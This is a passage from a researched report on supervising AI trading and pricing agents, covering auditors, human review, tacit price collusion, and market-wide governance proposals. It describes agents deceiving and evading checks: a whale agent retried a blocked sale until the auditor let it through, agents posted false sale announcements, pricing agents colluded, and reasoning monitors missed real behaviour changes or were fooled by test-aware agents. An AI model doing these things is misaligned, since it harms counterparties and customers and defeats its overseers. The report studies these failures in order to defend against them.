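Li and colleagues reconstructed one scheme in detail from a run with a rising market. The whale created a token called MOON and privately asked the promoter to generate interest in it. The promoter publicly predicted a large gain, and a retail trader bought some, citing that prediction. The auditor flagged the launch but allowed the retail trader's purchase.

In the third round the whale and the promoter tried to sell, and the auditor blocked both sales. Both still announced that they had sold. The retail trader reacted by selling half of its own tokens, and the auditor flagged that sale as a suspected pump-and-dump. Blocking the first two sales had not stopped the false messages about them from influencing another trader. Li and colleagues don't claim that anyone lost money, and the retail trader's balances suggest that it recovered everything it had spent on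 its tokens by selling that half.

The whale tried to sell four more times in rounds 49 to 52, and the auditor blocked every attempt. In round 53 the whale made another request of the same type, which the auditor flagged for a different suspected offence but did not block. By the end of the round the whale's 35 million tokens were gone and it had about $17,000 more in cash. The records don't link that request to the change in balance, so the sale is very likely but not proven.

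Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so an auditor that uses one and judges each request afresh may approve a request it blocked earlier. If the auditor blocks a certain request 80% of the time, an agent that makes the request five times has a 67% chance of getting it through at least once.

Li and colleagues suggest that a blocked request should count against later ones. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, already has such a rule. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a checker reviews the agent's riskier commands before they run, and the agent has to ask a person for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. On the simulated exchange, the same rule would have brought in a person before the whale's last sale, provided the whale made no permitted requests between the blocked ones.

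### Permitted actions that add up to a violation

Even an auditor that judges every request correctly can miss harm, because some rules apply to a total, a period or a group. The ten $400 contracts under a $500 payment cap were one example. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives two more that involve no fraud or attacker. A hospital's agent brings forward several discharges, each with a good reason, but together they break a rule on observation time. An agent that manages a mobile network repeatedly lowers the priority of public-safety traffic. Each change passes its check, but the network eventually misses a required recovery deadline.

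Fraud can be harder to spot because each participant may do only one innocent-looking part of it. Agents on the simulated exchange were free to issue a token, praise it or buy it. The MOON scheme became visible only when the researchers compared the messages, trades and balances of several agents.

Totals are the easiest part to fix because ordinary software can track them. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on simulated trading agents, including a cap on the total size of an account's open orders. The checks reduced a market-making agent's two-way trading volume by about 15%. But the cap caused only 9 of the 89 rejections, while a limit on how many different prices the agent could quote caused 63. Every alert in these tests came from an agent accidentally trading with itself. The checks automatically reject such orders, so alerts fell to zero even though the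 agent had not become more careful.

To recognise a scheme involving several agents, an auditor needs to know what the other agents are saying, but extra information can make its judgements worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes AI overseers that judged work with and without a detailed record of how it had been done. With the record, the share of errors they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it concerned cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

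According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the checker so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The checker also performed worse in tests when it saw those messages together with the agent's tool output. Li and colleagues' auditor was given almost the opposite information. It read what the agent under review had said, but nothing that others had said to that agent.

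The MOON case is good evidence that a check of this design can fail in this way, but it is a poor guide to how often that would happen. One small model played all ten traders, the researchers wrote misconduct into the traders' roles, and the prices came from only two historical periods. A better-informed auditor might have blocked the last sale. The verdict rates don't carry over to ordinary business either. The auditor flagged or blocked 48% of all requests, which may have been reasonable among agents with orders to cheat but would be unworkable in a firm where nearly every order is honest.

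### Why most alarms are false

When violations are rare, even an accurate auditor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose agents make 100,000 transactions a day, 100 of which are violations, and an auditor catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 1% of the honest transactions. Each day it raises 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 91 hours a day, enough work for more than 11 full-time staff.

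The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Real flags | False flags | Share real | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8% | 91 |
| Auditor catches every violation | 100 | 999 | 9% | 92 |
| Each review takes 2.5 minutes | 90 | 999 | 8% | 45 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.5% | 90 | 500 | 15% | 49 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 16 |

Lowering the false alarm rate helps most. Halving the review time saves slightly more hours than halving the false alarms, but 11 out of 12 flags are still wrong, and reviewers have less time to spot the one that is right. False alarms can also be cut further than review time, because a tenfold reduction in false alarms is possible but nobody can judge a supply contract in 30 seconds.

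Anthropic achieved a larger reduction by having a slower check reconsider whatever a fast filter stops. On 10,000 real commands, this cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous commands it missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. At these measured rates, the auditor in the example would raise 83 real flags and 400 false ones, and reviewing them all would take 40 hours.

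Error rates also depend heavily on settings and test cases. The checker in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting and 18 of 50 in its strictest. Even zero blocks in 50 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, which would mean more than 5,000 false alarms a day in the example. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which Anthropic's checker missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 19.8% of the others. A second-hand summary deserves less weight than a full study, but it is a reason not to rely on Anthropic's figures alone.

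A low overall rate of false alarms can hide a much higher rate for one trader. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of legitimate sessions overall. All of these false alarms involved one large market maker, which was flagged in 15 of its 100 sessions, while none of the 400 sessions by other legitimate traders were flagged.

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms are also prone to approval fatigue. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each person's approval requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results come from the company that sells the product, and the testers were not risking their own work. If reviewers caught the same share of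 the 90 real violations flagged in the example, they would stop only 12, though people hired to investigate flags would presumably do better.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what such fatigue could do. It assumes a hypothetical reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. If a coding agent's guard sends all 125 actions in a test set to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends only 64% of the actions, 42% get through. The exact percentages mean little because Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, but the model shows how sending people more cases can make a system less safe.

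### Flagging, blocking or waiting for a person

In Li and colleagues' experiment, flagging a trade did not change it. Flags are useful only if somebody acts on them in time, and a 2022 case shows how hard that can be. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London broker, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field, creating an order worth $444 billion.

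The order system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single window, with only 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of these were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The trader dismissed the rest all at once. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, but they applied to each share separately. No hard block covered the order's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. It lost $48 million.

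The monitoring staff didn't stop the order either. A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about large orders and passed none on. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team sent its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Citigroup had also loosened an automatic control that suspended an order when the share's price moved by 5%. In March 2020 the firm raised this limit to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the accident.

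Blocking flagged trades works without anyone reading an alert, but each false alarm stops a legitimate transaction. In the invented example, blocking everything the auditor flags would stop 999 legitimate transactions to prevent 90 violations, or about 11 for each violation. This is worthwhile only if a violation costs more than 11 times as much as a wrongly stopped transaction. Resubmitting a routine order for bearings may cost almost nothing, but the delay could be expensive if it halts a production line.

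The rarer violations are, the worse a missed error must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify using the detailed record. For the overseers in *Beyond Accuracy*, the record was worth using only if a missed error was about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, in a calculation where half of the items were flawed. If only 100 items in 100,000 were flawed, the same error rates would require a missed error to be about 15,000 times as bad.

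Hard blocks therefore suit limits that legitimate transactions never approach. Citigroup has since added a hard block at $4 billion for a whole group of orders. The trader had meant to sell $58 million, so this block should almost never stop a legitimate sale.

*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a design with a further verdict that sends the action to a person before it goes ahead. This makes sense for large or unusual deals. But if it applied to all 1,089 flags, four reviewers working eight hours each could clear only 384 a day, and the queue would grow by 705 every day, in effect blocking most of the orders in it.

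The automated check causes a shorter delay. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), an AI judge took about four seconds per case, compared with about a thousandth of a second for a simple statistical detector. Four seconds hardly matter for bearings that take days to arrive, but they would add more than an hour for an agent that buys 1,000 pages of data one after another. The judge also missed more failures. When each method flagged a tenth of the cases, the judge found 13% of the tasks that agents had wrongly reported as successful, while the detector found 72%, though half of the detector's flags were false.

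People remain responsible whichever verdict a firm prefers. The FCA fined Citigroup's broker £27.8 million for poor controls, although one trader had made the typing error and dismissed the warnings. The 284 alerts that nobody escalated were part of the case against the firm. Flagging trades without reviewing the flags may therefore leave a firm worse off legally, because its records show that its systems had issued warnings.

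An auditor may also block a legitimate trade, and the person affected may not know enough to challenge it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that people affected by an agent's action need a way to challenge it and have it reviewed, and notes that this right can exist formally while the person complaining has no reference number for the action. If the manufacturer's auditor blocked an order for bearings, the supplier might know only that the order never came. To contest the decision, the supplier would have to learn that the order had been blocked, why, and who at the manufacturer could lift the block.

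## Price collusion between agents and monitoring of whole markets

A firm that audits its own agents looks for actions that could hurt the firm. It has little reason to look for tacit collusion, which harms its customers and adds to its own profit. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. Two selling agents can arrive at it just by reacting to each other's prices.

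### Two sellers at $9

Suppose two suppliers sell identical boxes of bearings that cost them $6 each, and customers buy 1,000 boxes a week. Each supplier has an agent that sets its price. The supplier with the lower price gets every customer, and the two split the customers if their prices are equal, as in the standard pricing game that *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) describes.

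If both agents charge $9 for a box that costs $6 to supply, each sells 500 boxes and earns 500 × $3 = $1,500 a week. An agent that cut its price to $8.90 would take the whole market and earn 1,000 × $2.90 = $2,900. The other agent would then go lower, and the price would fall until it was near $6 and neither supplier made a profit.

That is how competition should work, but it depends on how the rival responds. If the rival always takes a week to respond to a cut, the first agent earns an extra $1,400 in that week. If the rival then drops to $6, the first agent loses $1,500 a week compared with staying at $9, so the gain is gone within another week. If the rival instead matches the $8.90, each supplier earns $1,450 a week, which is $50 less than at $9, so the gain lasts 28 weeks.

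Faster responses make price cuts much less attractive. If the rival matches the cut within an hour, the first agent gains only about $8, and even a matched price of $8.90 cancels that gain in 28 hours. Agents that constantly watch each other's prices therefore have little reason to compete. Each learns that its rival matches price cuts, and both stay at $9 without exchanging a message. The law firm Linklaters describes a 2025 experiment in which agents punished a rival's price cut with steep cuts of their own, then returned to high prices.

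### Why supervision by the owner doesn't help

Customers pay $3,000 a week more than they would at $6, and all of it goes to the suppliers. A supplier that read every log would find that its agent had followed instructions and made money. The supplier can still decide, see, stop and correct what its agent does, but it has no reason to interfere. A policing agent that enforces the supplier's own limits also has nothing to block.

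Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Most of the failures they discuss harm the firm that runs the agent, but collusion typically benefits that firm at consumers' expense.

The buyer is therefore the one who loses control. The manufacturer's buying agent asks both suppliers for a quote, and both quote $9. Comparing quotes is normally a good way to detect an overcharge, but here it makes $9 look like the going rate.

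### From trial-and-error programs to language models

Economists first found tacit collusion in much simpler software that did not use language models. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that learned prices by trial and error. The sellers ended up charging more than the competitive price, although nobody had programmed them to collude (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, 2026). Reid and colleagues cite some evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing software.

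Pricing programs that learn by trial and error start with more or less random prices, which may discourage firms from using them. Language models can set sensible prices from the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. After each round, an agent saw every firm's price, along with its own sales and profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

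The wording of the instructions substantially affected how far prices rose. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), one version stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. An owner could therefore influence how far prices rise without mentioning collusion. Fish and colleagues also found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices, much as in the $9 example.

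Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the market without being instructed to.

But language models don't always collude. The consultancy Keystone ran a two-seller market for 3,000 rounds at a time, eight times with GPT-4o and eight times with o3-mini, and prices settled at the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that the agents' patience affects collusion. When both agents cared about future profit, they kept prices 22% above the competitive level with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it with a recent closed-source model. Differences between the agents generally weakened the effect, but a difference in model size alone did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price.

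### Telling agents that someone is watching

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether the threat of monitoring restores competition. Its main experiments use a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Two copies of the model compete for 300 rounds, and the researchers run each experiment 20 times.

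Each unit costs $1 in this market. Competition would lead to a price of about $1.47, above cost because buyers don't treat the two products as identical, and a monopolist would charge about $1.93. The researchers measure collusion by the "profit gain":

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. Agents told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average and earned 27.36 per round, compared with 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. Their profit gain was therefore (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30) = 0.44.

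The researchers then added a sentence saying that the government was monitoring the agents' behaviour, their thoughts or both. The table shows the average profit gain.

| Monitoring mentioned in the instructions | Told to maximise profit | Also given a hint to cooperate | Told outright to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Behaviour | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Thoughts | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
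| Both | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Seven of the nine averages with a warning are lower than the average without one, but ordinary variation between runs could explain all seven drops. The only change too large to be explained by such variation is an increase, from 0.32 to 0.62, when agents with a hint to cooperate also read that the government was monitoring their thoughts.

This is good evidence that a warning alone is unreliable with this small model. It is weaker evidence about real monitoring, because nobody checked the prices or penalized agents that colluded. The position paper also doesn't report the monitoring test for a larger model, which may respond differently. When the researchers told the small model to avoid collusion, its average price rose to $1.90 and profits fell, so both customers and sellers were worse off. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.4 priced almost exactly at the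 competitive level, and its profit gain fell from 0.20 to zero. A supplier could therefore probably stop a capable agent from colluding by telling it not to, but would give up profit.

The researchers also tested a supervisor that could act, a "Warden" agent that ran on the same small model, saw the firms' prices and profits, and could fine them. The profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.39 with two sellers and rose from 0.15 to 0.31 with three, but neither change was clearly more than chance. The test was weak because the Warden was instructed to keep fines small, and they came to only about 3–5% of profits. In the $9 example, a 4% fine would take $60 a week from a supplier that would lose all $1,500 if it competed. Heavier penalties can work, at least on simpler programs. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which collusion nearly disappeared once the penalty was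 large enough.

### What an agent's reasoning reveals

A supervisor might instead read the reasoning a model writes before it sets a price. This can expose an agent that has been told to collude. In the position paper, another copy of the model read the agents' reasoning and rated how likely they were to be colluding. Agents told to collude scored 6.4 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for agents told only to maximise profit.

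Without such orders, monitors may learn much less from an agent's reasoning. The researchers altered the small model's internal calculations to make it compete or collude. The profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but the probability of collusion estimated from its reasoning stayed between 32% and 34%. None of the seven models that judged the reasoning tracked the change in behaviour. Because the researchers had tampered with the model, this doesn't show how often an ordinary agent's reasoning is misleading, but it is a good reason not to rely on reasoning alone.

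The position paper therefore proposes that agents should have to pass a behavioural test and be certified before they may set prices. The tests would be secret and change often, and examiners would measure prices and profits against a variety of opponents. Changing an agent's instructions afterwards would void its certificate. An agent might recognise the test and compete only during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted less pollution in tests than on the road. The researchers suggest looking for signs of this in the model's internal workings, since its written answers might not show any.

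### Monitoring a whole market

Certification happens before an agent starts trading, so somebody still has to watch what the agents do together. Reid and colleagues and Idowu and colleagues both suggest doing this for the market as a whole. Their proposals fit together roughly as follows:

1. **Shared logs.** Each firm signs the records of its own agents' actions, and the records go into a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature doesn't prove that a record is true, but it commits the firm to it.
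2. **Statistical screens.** Software searches the log for suspicious patterns, such as prices that rise together or bidders that take turns winning. Regulators already use such screens in electricity markets and public tenders.
3. **Independent overseers.** Supervisory agents with no stake in the trade run the screens. The people who operate the trading agents don't control the thresholds for an alarm.
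4. **Audits.** Alarms trigger closer examination, and random audits make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Auditors can replay past trades under changed conditions.
5. **Intervention.** A weak signal leads to more scrutiny, and a strong one to restrictions, suspension or referral to a person. People can also freeze the market.

Reid and colleagues give the example of an online marketplace whose terms forbid price collusion. Each seller monitors its agent's reasoning and must report and withdraw the agent if it shows signs of colluding. If that fails, the marketplace's own screening system detects the matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents.

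The proposal depends heavily on the second safeguard, the screen, because only the screen could work without the sellers' cooperation. The first safeguard is also subject to the doubts about written reasoning.

### Why matching prices are weak evidence

A screen would flag it if both bearing suppliers raised their prices from $7 to $9 in the same week. But steel might have become more expensive, or both agents might run on the same model and have reacted the same way to the same news. Idowu and colleagues consider this the fundamental difficulty of monitoring, because shared training data or similar designs can produce behaviour that looks like coordination. They add that in new markets nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like.

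| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Higher costs | Both suppliers' invoices show that a box now costs about $2 more |
| The same model reacting to the same news | Costs are unchanged, but copies of the agent raise the price even without seeing the rival's |
| Tacit collusion | Costs are unchanged, and a copy of the agent stays at $9 when it could win every customer at $8.90 |

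The second and third explanations can both be true. A shared model can innocently explain similar prices, but it also calls for closer scrutiny because agents that share one may be more likely to collude. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion.

Even the last test in the table isn't conclusive, since an agent might hold its price because it can't supply every customer. Agents could also learn to avoid the screen. A screen for identical prices would miss agents charging $8.95 and $9.05, though customers would pay almost the same as if the prices matched. Like the automated auditor, such a screen could also produce mostly false alarms, because innocent matches are common.

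### Who holds the data and who pays the overseer

To rule out higher costs, the overseer needs the suppliers' invoices, which they would be reluctant to share. Sharing them carelessly could also make collusion easier, since a supplier that can see its rival's costs can better predict how the rival will respond to a price cut.

A tool that collects competitors' data can itself come under investigation. On March 2, 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, began investigating Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. The CMA suspects that the hotel chains shared sensitive information through a CoStar tool. The law firm Osborne Clarke cautions that the CMA has not decided whether anyone broke the law. A shared log should therefore let the overseer read each supplier's records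 but not let suppliers read each other's.

A market's operator is well placed to detect collusion because it sees every price, but it may profit from letting collusion continue. For example, a marketplace that takes 10% of sales earns $900 a week when 1,000 boxes sell at $9, but only $600 when they sell at $6. Competition that lowered the price to $6 would leave it worse off unless sales rose to at least 1,500 boxes. A marketplace that fears losing buyers to a cheaper rival has a reason to act against collusion, but a dominant one may not. An outside overseer would be better, provided its pay doesn't depend on sales and the marketplace can't dismiss it for reporting suspected collusion.

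Automatic suspension also seems poorly suited to this harm. Circuit breakers suit a crash that develops in seconds, whereas two suppliers charging $9 overcharge their customers by a steady $3,000 a week. A person could investigate for several days without the damage growing much. Suspending both suppliers might leave buyers with no bearings to buy, unless the suppliers could set prices by hand in the meantime. If a person finds collusion, the marketplace could order refunds, but it would first have to estimate the competitive price.

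Buyers can sometimes make collusion harder without an overseer. Idowu and colleagues note that competition specialists often recommend sealed bids, because a supplier can undercut its rival without the rival noticing immediately. If the manufacturer requested sealed bids for 5,000 boxes, a supplier that bid $8.90 could win the whole order and make a profit of $14,500, compared with $7,500 from half the order at $9. Its rival couldn't respond until the next order.

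### How tests can overstate a monitor's performance

Sellers of collusion monitors will presumably provide test results. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) identify three ways such results can overstate a monitor's performance. They studied simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to push for a particular decision, and scored monitors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

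A monitor may score well because its test data already includes the outcome. A rule based only on the committee's votes scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A price screen would have the same advantage if it were tested on the weeks after prices reached $9. Testers should check whether it raises an alarm earlier, before customers have paid much.

A monitor may also detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to collude. The score of the best detector that Mohsin and Rahman built from the models' internal activity fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction. The suppliers' agents at $9 never received such an instruction, so a monitor trained on agents told to collude might miss them completely.

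Finally, a monitor may look impressive compared with one that reads messages if the messages contained no evidence to find. In 57% of the attempts, no colluding agent argued publicly for its goal before the vote. If pricing agents never communicated, a monitor that reads messages would have nothing to detect, so outperforming it would prove very little.

### What competition law requires

If the two suppliers' agents arrive at $9 independently, the suppliers are probably not breaking the law. Linklaters writes that parallel pricing is unlawful only if there is an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination. It also says that illegal price signalling has always been hard to tell from lawful reactions to a rival's price.

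A concerted practice can exist without a formal agreement. Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* describes the Eturas case of 2016, in which Lithuanian travel agencies used a booking platform that capped their discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. If a marketplace told every selling agent to charge at least $9, a supplier that knew and did nothing would be taking a similar risk. It's less clear whether the supplier would be liable if only its agent had read the instruction.

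Firms can also get into trouble by taking pricing advice from the same source. The law firm Bristows reports that in May 2026 the Danish competition authority formally warned the provider of an AI accounting assistant that compared users' fees. In the authority's example, the assistant suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charged less than the local average.

The CMA published a statement, *AI and collusion*, on March 4, 2026, two days after announcing the hotel investigation. The statement says that algorithms and AI increasingly influence market outcomes, including the prices people pay. TLT sees the CMA's recent work as a clear signal that the regulator is examining whether pricing tools and AI agents help competitors collude. This scrutiny does not make tacit collusion illegal, though.

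Some governments are making it easier to bring a collusion case. California has passed a law that protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy, according to the position paper. Mexico's competition authority is considering whether software providers should be liable for failing to prevent collusion even without proof of intent, according to Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities*.

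The position paper would go further and require firms to prove that their agents compete. Critics could object that this holds software to a stricter standard than people, since a human manager may lawfully match a rival's price. The paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because it is hard to sustain and prove, not because it is harmless. That argument is persuasive if agents collude more easily than people, but Keystone's results and those for GPT-5.4 suggest that this depends on the model and its instructions. A marketplace could act sooner by banning tacit collusion in its terms, as in Reid and colleagues' example. Sellers that joined would then be bound by contract even where competition law allows their prices.

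## Proposals for courts, auditors and penalties in agent economies

A marketplace that bans tacit collusion needs somebody to decide whether two suppliers have broken the ban, and a penalty that outweighs $1,500 a week in extra profit. This is hard to arrange when the agents belong to many owners, because no owner has authority over the others. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose institutions for this situation, modelled on the separation of powers in a state. Agents would write the working rules, ordinary software would apply them, and people would judge violations.

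### Who does what in AgentCity

AgentCity's rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger that no participant can secretly alter. Ruan and Zhang reason that anyone can read the code an agent has agreed to, even though nobody can reliably inspect the agent's thinking.

People write the constitution, which sets the economy's purpose and hard limits, and the procedures for voting, bidding and punishment. Agents can't change either. They write only the contracts for particular jobs. Suppose twenty manufacturers' agents want to organise a joint purchase of bearings:

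1. One agent proposes a way to divide the job, for example into finding suppliers, testing samples and arranging freight. At least five agents must sponsor the proposal.
2. The agents read a briefing on past performance and discuss the proposal for up to three rounds.
3. They vote by ranking all the proposals. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part.
4. Software rejects the winning proposal if it breaks the constitution, for instance by exceeding the budget.
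5. A clerk agent fills in a contract template, and software checks that every figure matches the approved proposal.

Agents then bid for the tasks. By default, quality counts for 60% of a bid's score and price for 40%. Quality is the agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, multiplied by how well its skills fit the task. The price score is 1 minus the bid as a share of the budget. If the budget is $1,000, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a perfect fit that bids $800 scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so even with a perfect fit it would have to bid $200 to match that score. This protects buyers from unknown agents but makes it harder for newcomers to compete with established ones.

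In Ruan and Zhang's design, every agent must have a human principal and pay a deposit when it registers. Any tool or subagent it creates inherits the same principal, so a penalty can be traced back to a person. This works only if the first agent's principal is a real person, but the registration function in the draft code accepts any non-empty blockchain address. The design relies on the Registrar, one of four clerk agents assumed to be trustworthy, to ensure that a real person is behind that address.

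### How people override a decision

An Override Panel of at least five people, and preferably seven, can freeze or release agents, penalise their owners and amend the constitution. Cases reach the panel when monitoring software freezes an agent for unusual behaviour, when a statistical test finds agents voting suspiciously alike, or when a panel member spots a problem in the records.

Suppose the software freezes the bearings manufacturer's agent just after the agent agrees to a twelve-month contract. The panel reads the record and decides whether to release the agent. The manufacturer can't sit on the panel for this case because the rules exclude anyone linked to a participating agent. AgentCity therefore gives a panel of people, rather than the firm that has to pay for a deal, the power to override it.

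Before a high-risk contract takes effect, a panel member must also review and sign it. Ruan and Zhang estimate that this reviewer would find a backdoor in the code only 30–50% of the time. Reviewers would need a computer science degree and ten hours of training, which Ruan and Zhang consider too little for this kind of flaw.

Panel members also pay deposits, which the panel can confiscate by a two-thirds vote. On a $100,000 job with seven members, each would deposit about $14,300, so compensating five members for their lost deposits would cost about $71,400. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribing the panel would be irrational. That seems too strong, because a briber who could take the whole $100,000 would still make a profit. The two honest members also couldn't outvote the five corrupt ones to confiscate their deposits, so a separate watchdog would have to catch the corrupt members.

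### What Ruan and Zhang have tested

The April 2026 version of *AgentCity* reports no results from its main experiments, which were still running. Ruan and Zhang had completed only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. These pilots suggest that the simulation works but don't show whether the institutions are effective.

Ruan and Zhang plan an experiment with 200 agents, 200 rounds and four levels of governance, from no rules to the full system. Halfway through, they will add 15 misbehaving agents and remove 20 of the most reputable ones. They predict that agents under the full system will complete at least eight of ten projects, while agents without governance will complete fewer than four. They have stated in advance which results would refute these predictions.

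Even a successful experiment would not test the human part of the design, because a program with fixed decision rules will stand in for the judges. Five of the added agents will vote as a bloc, but they will submit identical rankings, which makes them as easy to detect as possible.

Under the default settings, the system's treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so the people in charge would have to raise fees or cut spending. Public contracts also take time to check. In Ruan and Zhang's example, a person spending five minutes on each link would need 12.5 hours to check a job with 50 small programs and 150 links between them. A public ledger lets the auditor see all the links, including those inside other companies, but doesn't make checking them faster. It may also reveal the manufacturer's suppliers to its rivals.

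*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from March, had proposed a similar separation of rule-making, execution and judgement, but with more emphasis on secure hardware and on checking results before anyone can use them. It sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a court run through blockchain contracts, whereas AgentCity relies on a panel of named people. Its evidence is even weaker, consisting only of a worked example of an international financial settlement. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, which has a financial interest in the idea because its proposed economy runs on its own token.

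### Signed receipts and a mixed group of auditors

Any court for agents needs evidence of what they did. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes that separate software sign a receipt whenever an agent uses a tool. Each receipt contains an identifier, the name of the tool, the time, and hashes of what the agent sent and what came back. The software refuses any tool request that would bypass this step.

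A group of audit agents compares the receipts with a file in which the owner has listed the agent's goals and forbidden actions. The group uses fixed rules, a small model trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, and a check of whether the agent's explanations fit its goals. Combining different methods is meant to make them less likely to fail in the same way. If the manufacturer's agent sent a supplier the production forecast, a rule would catch this if the forecast were on the forbidden list. Otherwise, the trained model might still flag it because buying agents rarely send such files. When the combined score drops too low, the agent has to explain its actions, and control software can pause it or take away a tool.

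In 150 test episodes, Gupta's system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for simpler log monitoring. Removing the receipts slowed detection by 13.4 seconds, and removing the audit agents slowed it by 9.8 seconds, so records seem to matter at least as much as auditors for fast detection.

These numbers need caution because Gupta reports some of them inconsistently. The false alarm rate is 9% in the results table but under 7% in the text. The text also gives a 12.4% improvement in detection time, while the table implies 45%. Gupta doesn't report how many violations the auditors missed, which is the figure a firm would most want.

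A valid receipt is good evidence that the agent used a particular tool at a particular time, and that nobody has changed the record since. If the manufacturer has kept the original message, it can prove exactly what its agent sent by showing that the hash matches. This assumes that nobody has stolen the signing key.

Like a valid payment mandate, a valid receipt can record a bad decision. It can also record a false statement, such as a supplier's lie that it has only 5,000 bearings left, which the software will sign as an accurate record of what the supplier said. The agent's signed explanation may have had little to do with its decision. A hash alone doesn't reveal a message's contents, so an investigator without the original might not learn that the agent had sent a forecast.

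### Four layers of protection

Nenad Tomašev, who led *Virtual Agent Economies*, also led *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on how to combine such safeguards. The paper warns that many limited agents could together develop abilities that none has alone, possibly without anyone noticing at first. It recommends four layers of protection for markets where agents trade.

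| Layer | Main measures | Example from the bearings market |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Verified owners, deposits, circuit breakers, controlled contact with the outside world | A supplier's agent loses a $1,000 deposit if it breaks the rules |
| Safety of each agent | Certification, resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch | The market refuses an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a quote |
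| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of risks, trained human overseers, tools for investigators | Software notices that two sellers' prices keep rising together |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, licensed auditors, limits on market power | An insurer charges more to cover a poorly supervised agent |

If each of the four layers misses 10% of violations, one violation in 10,000 gets past all of them when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same violations.

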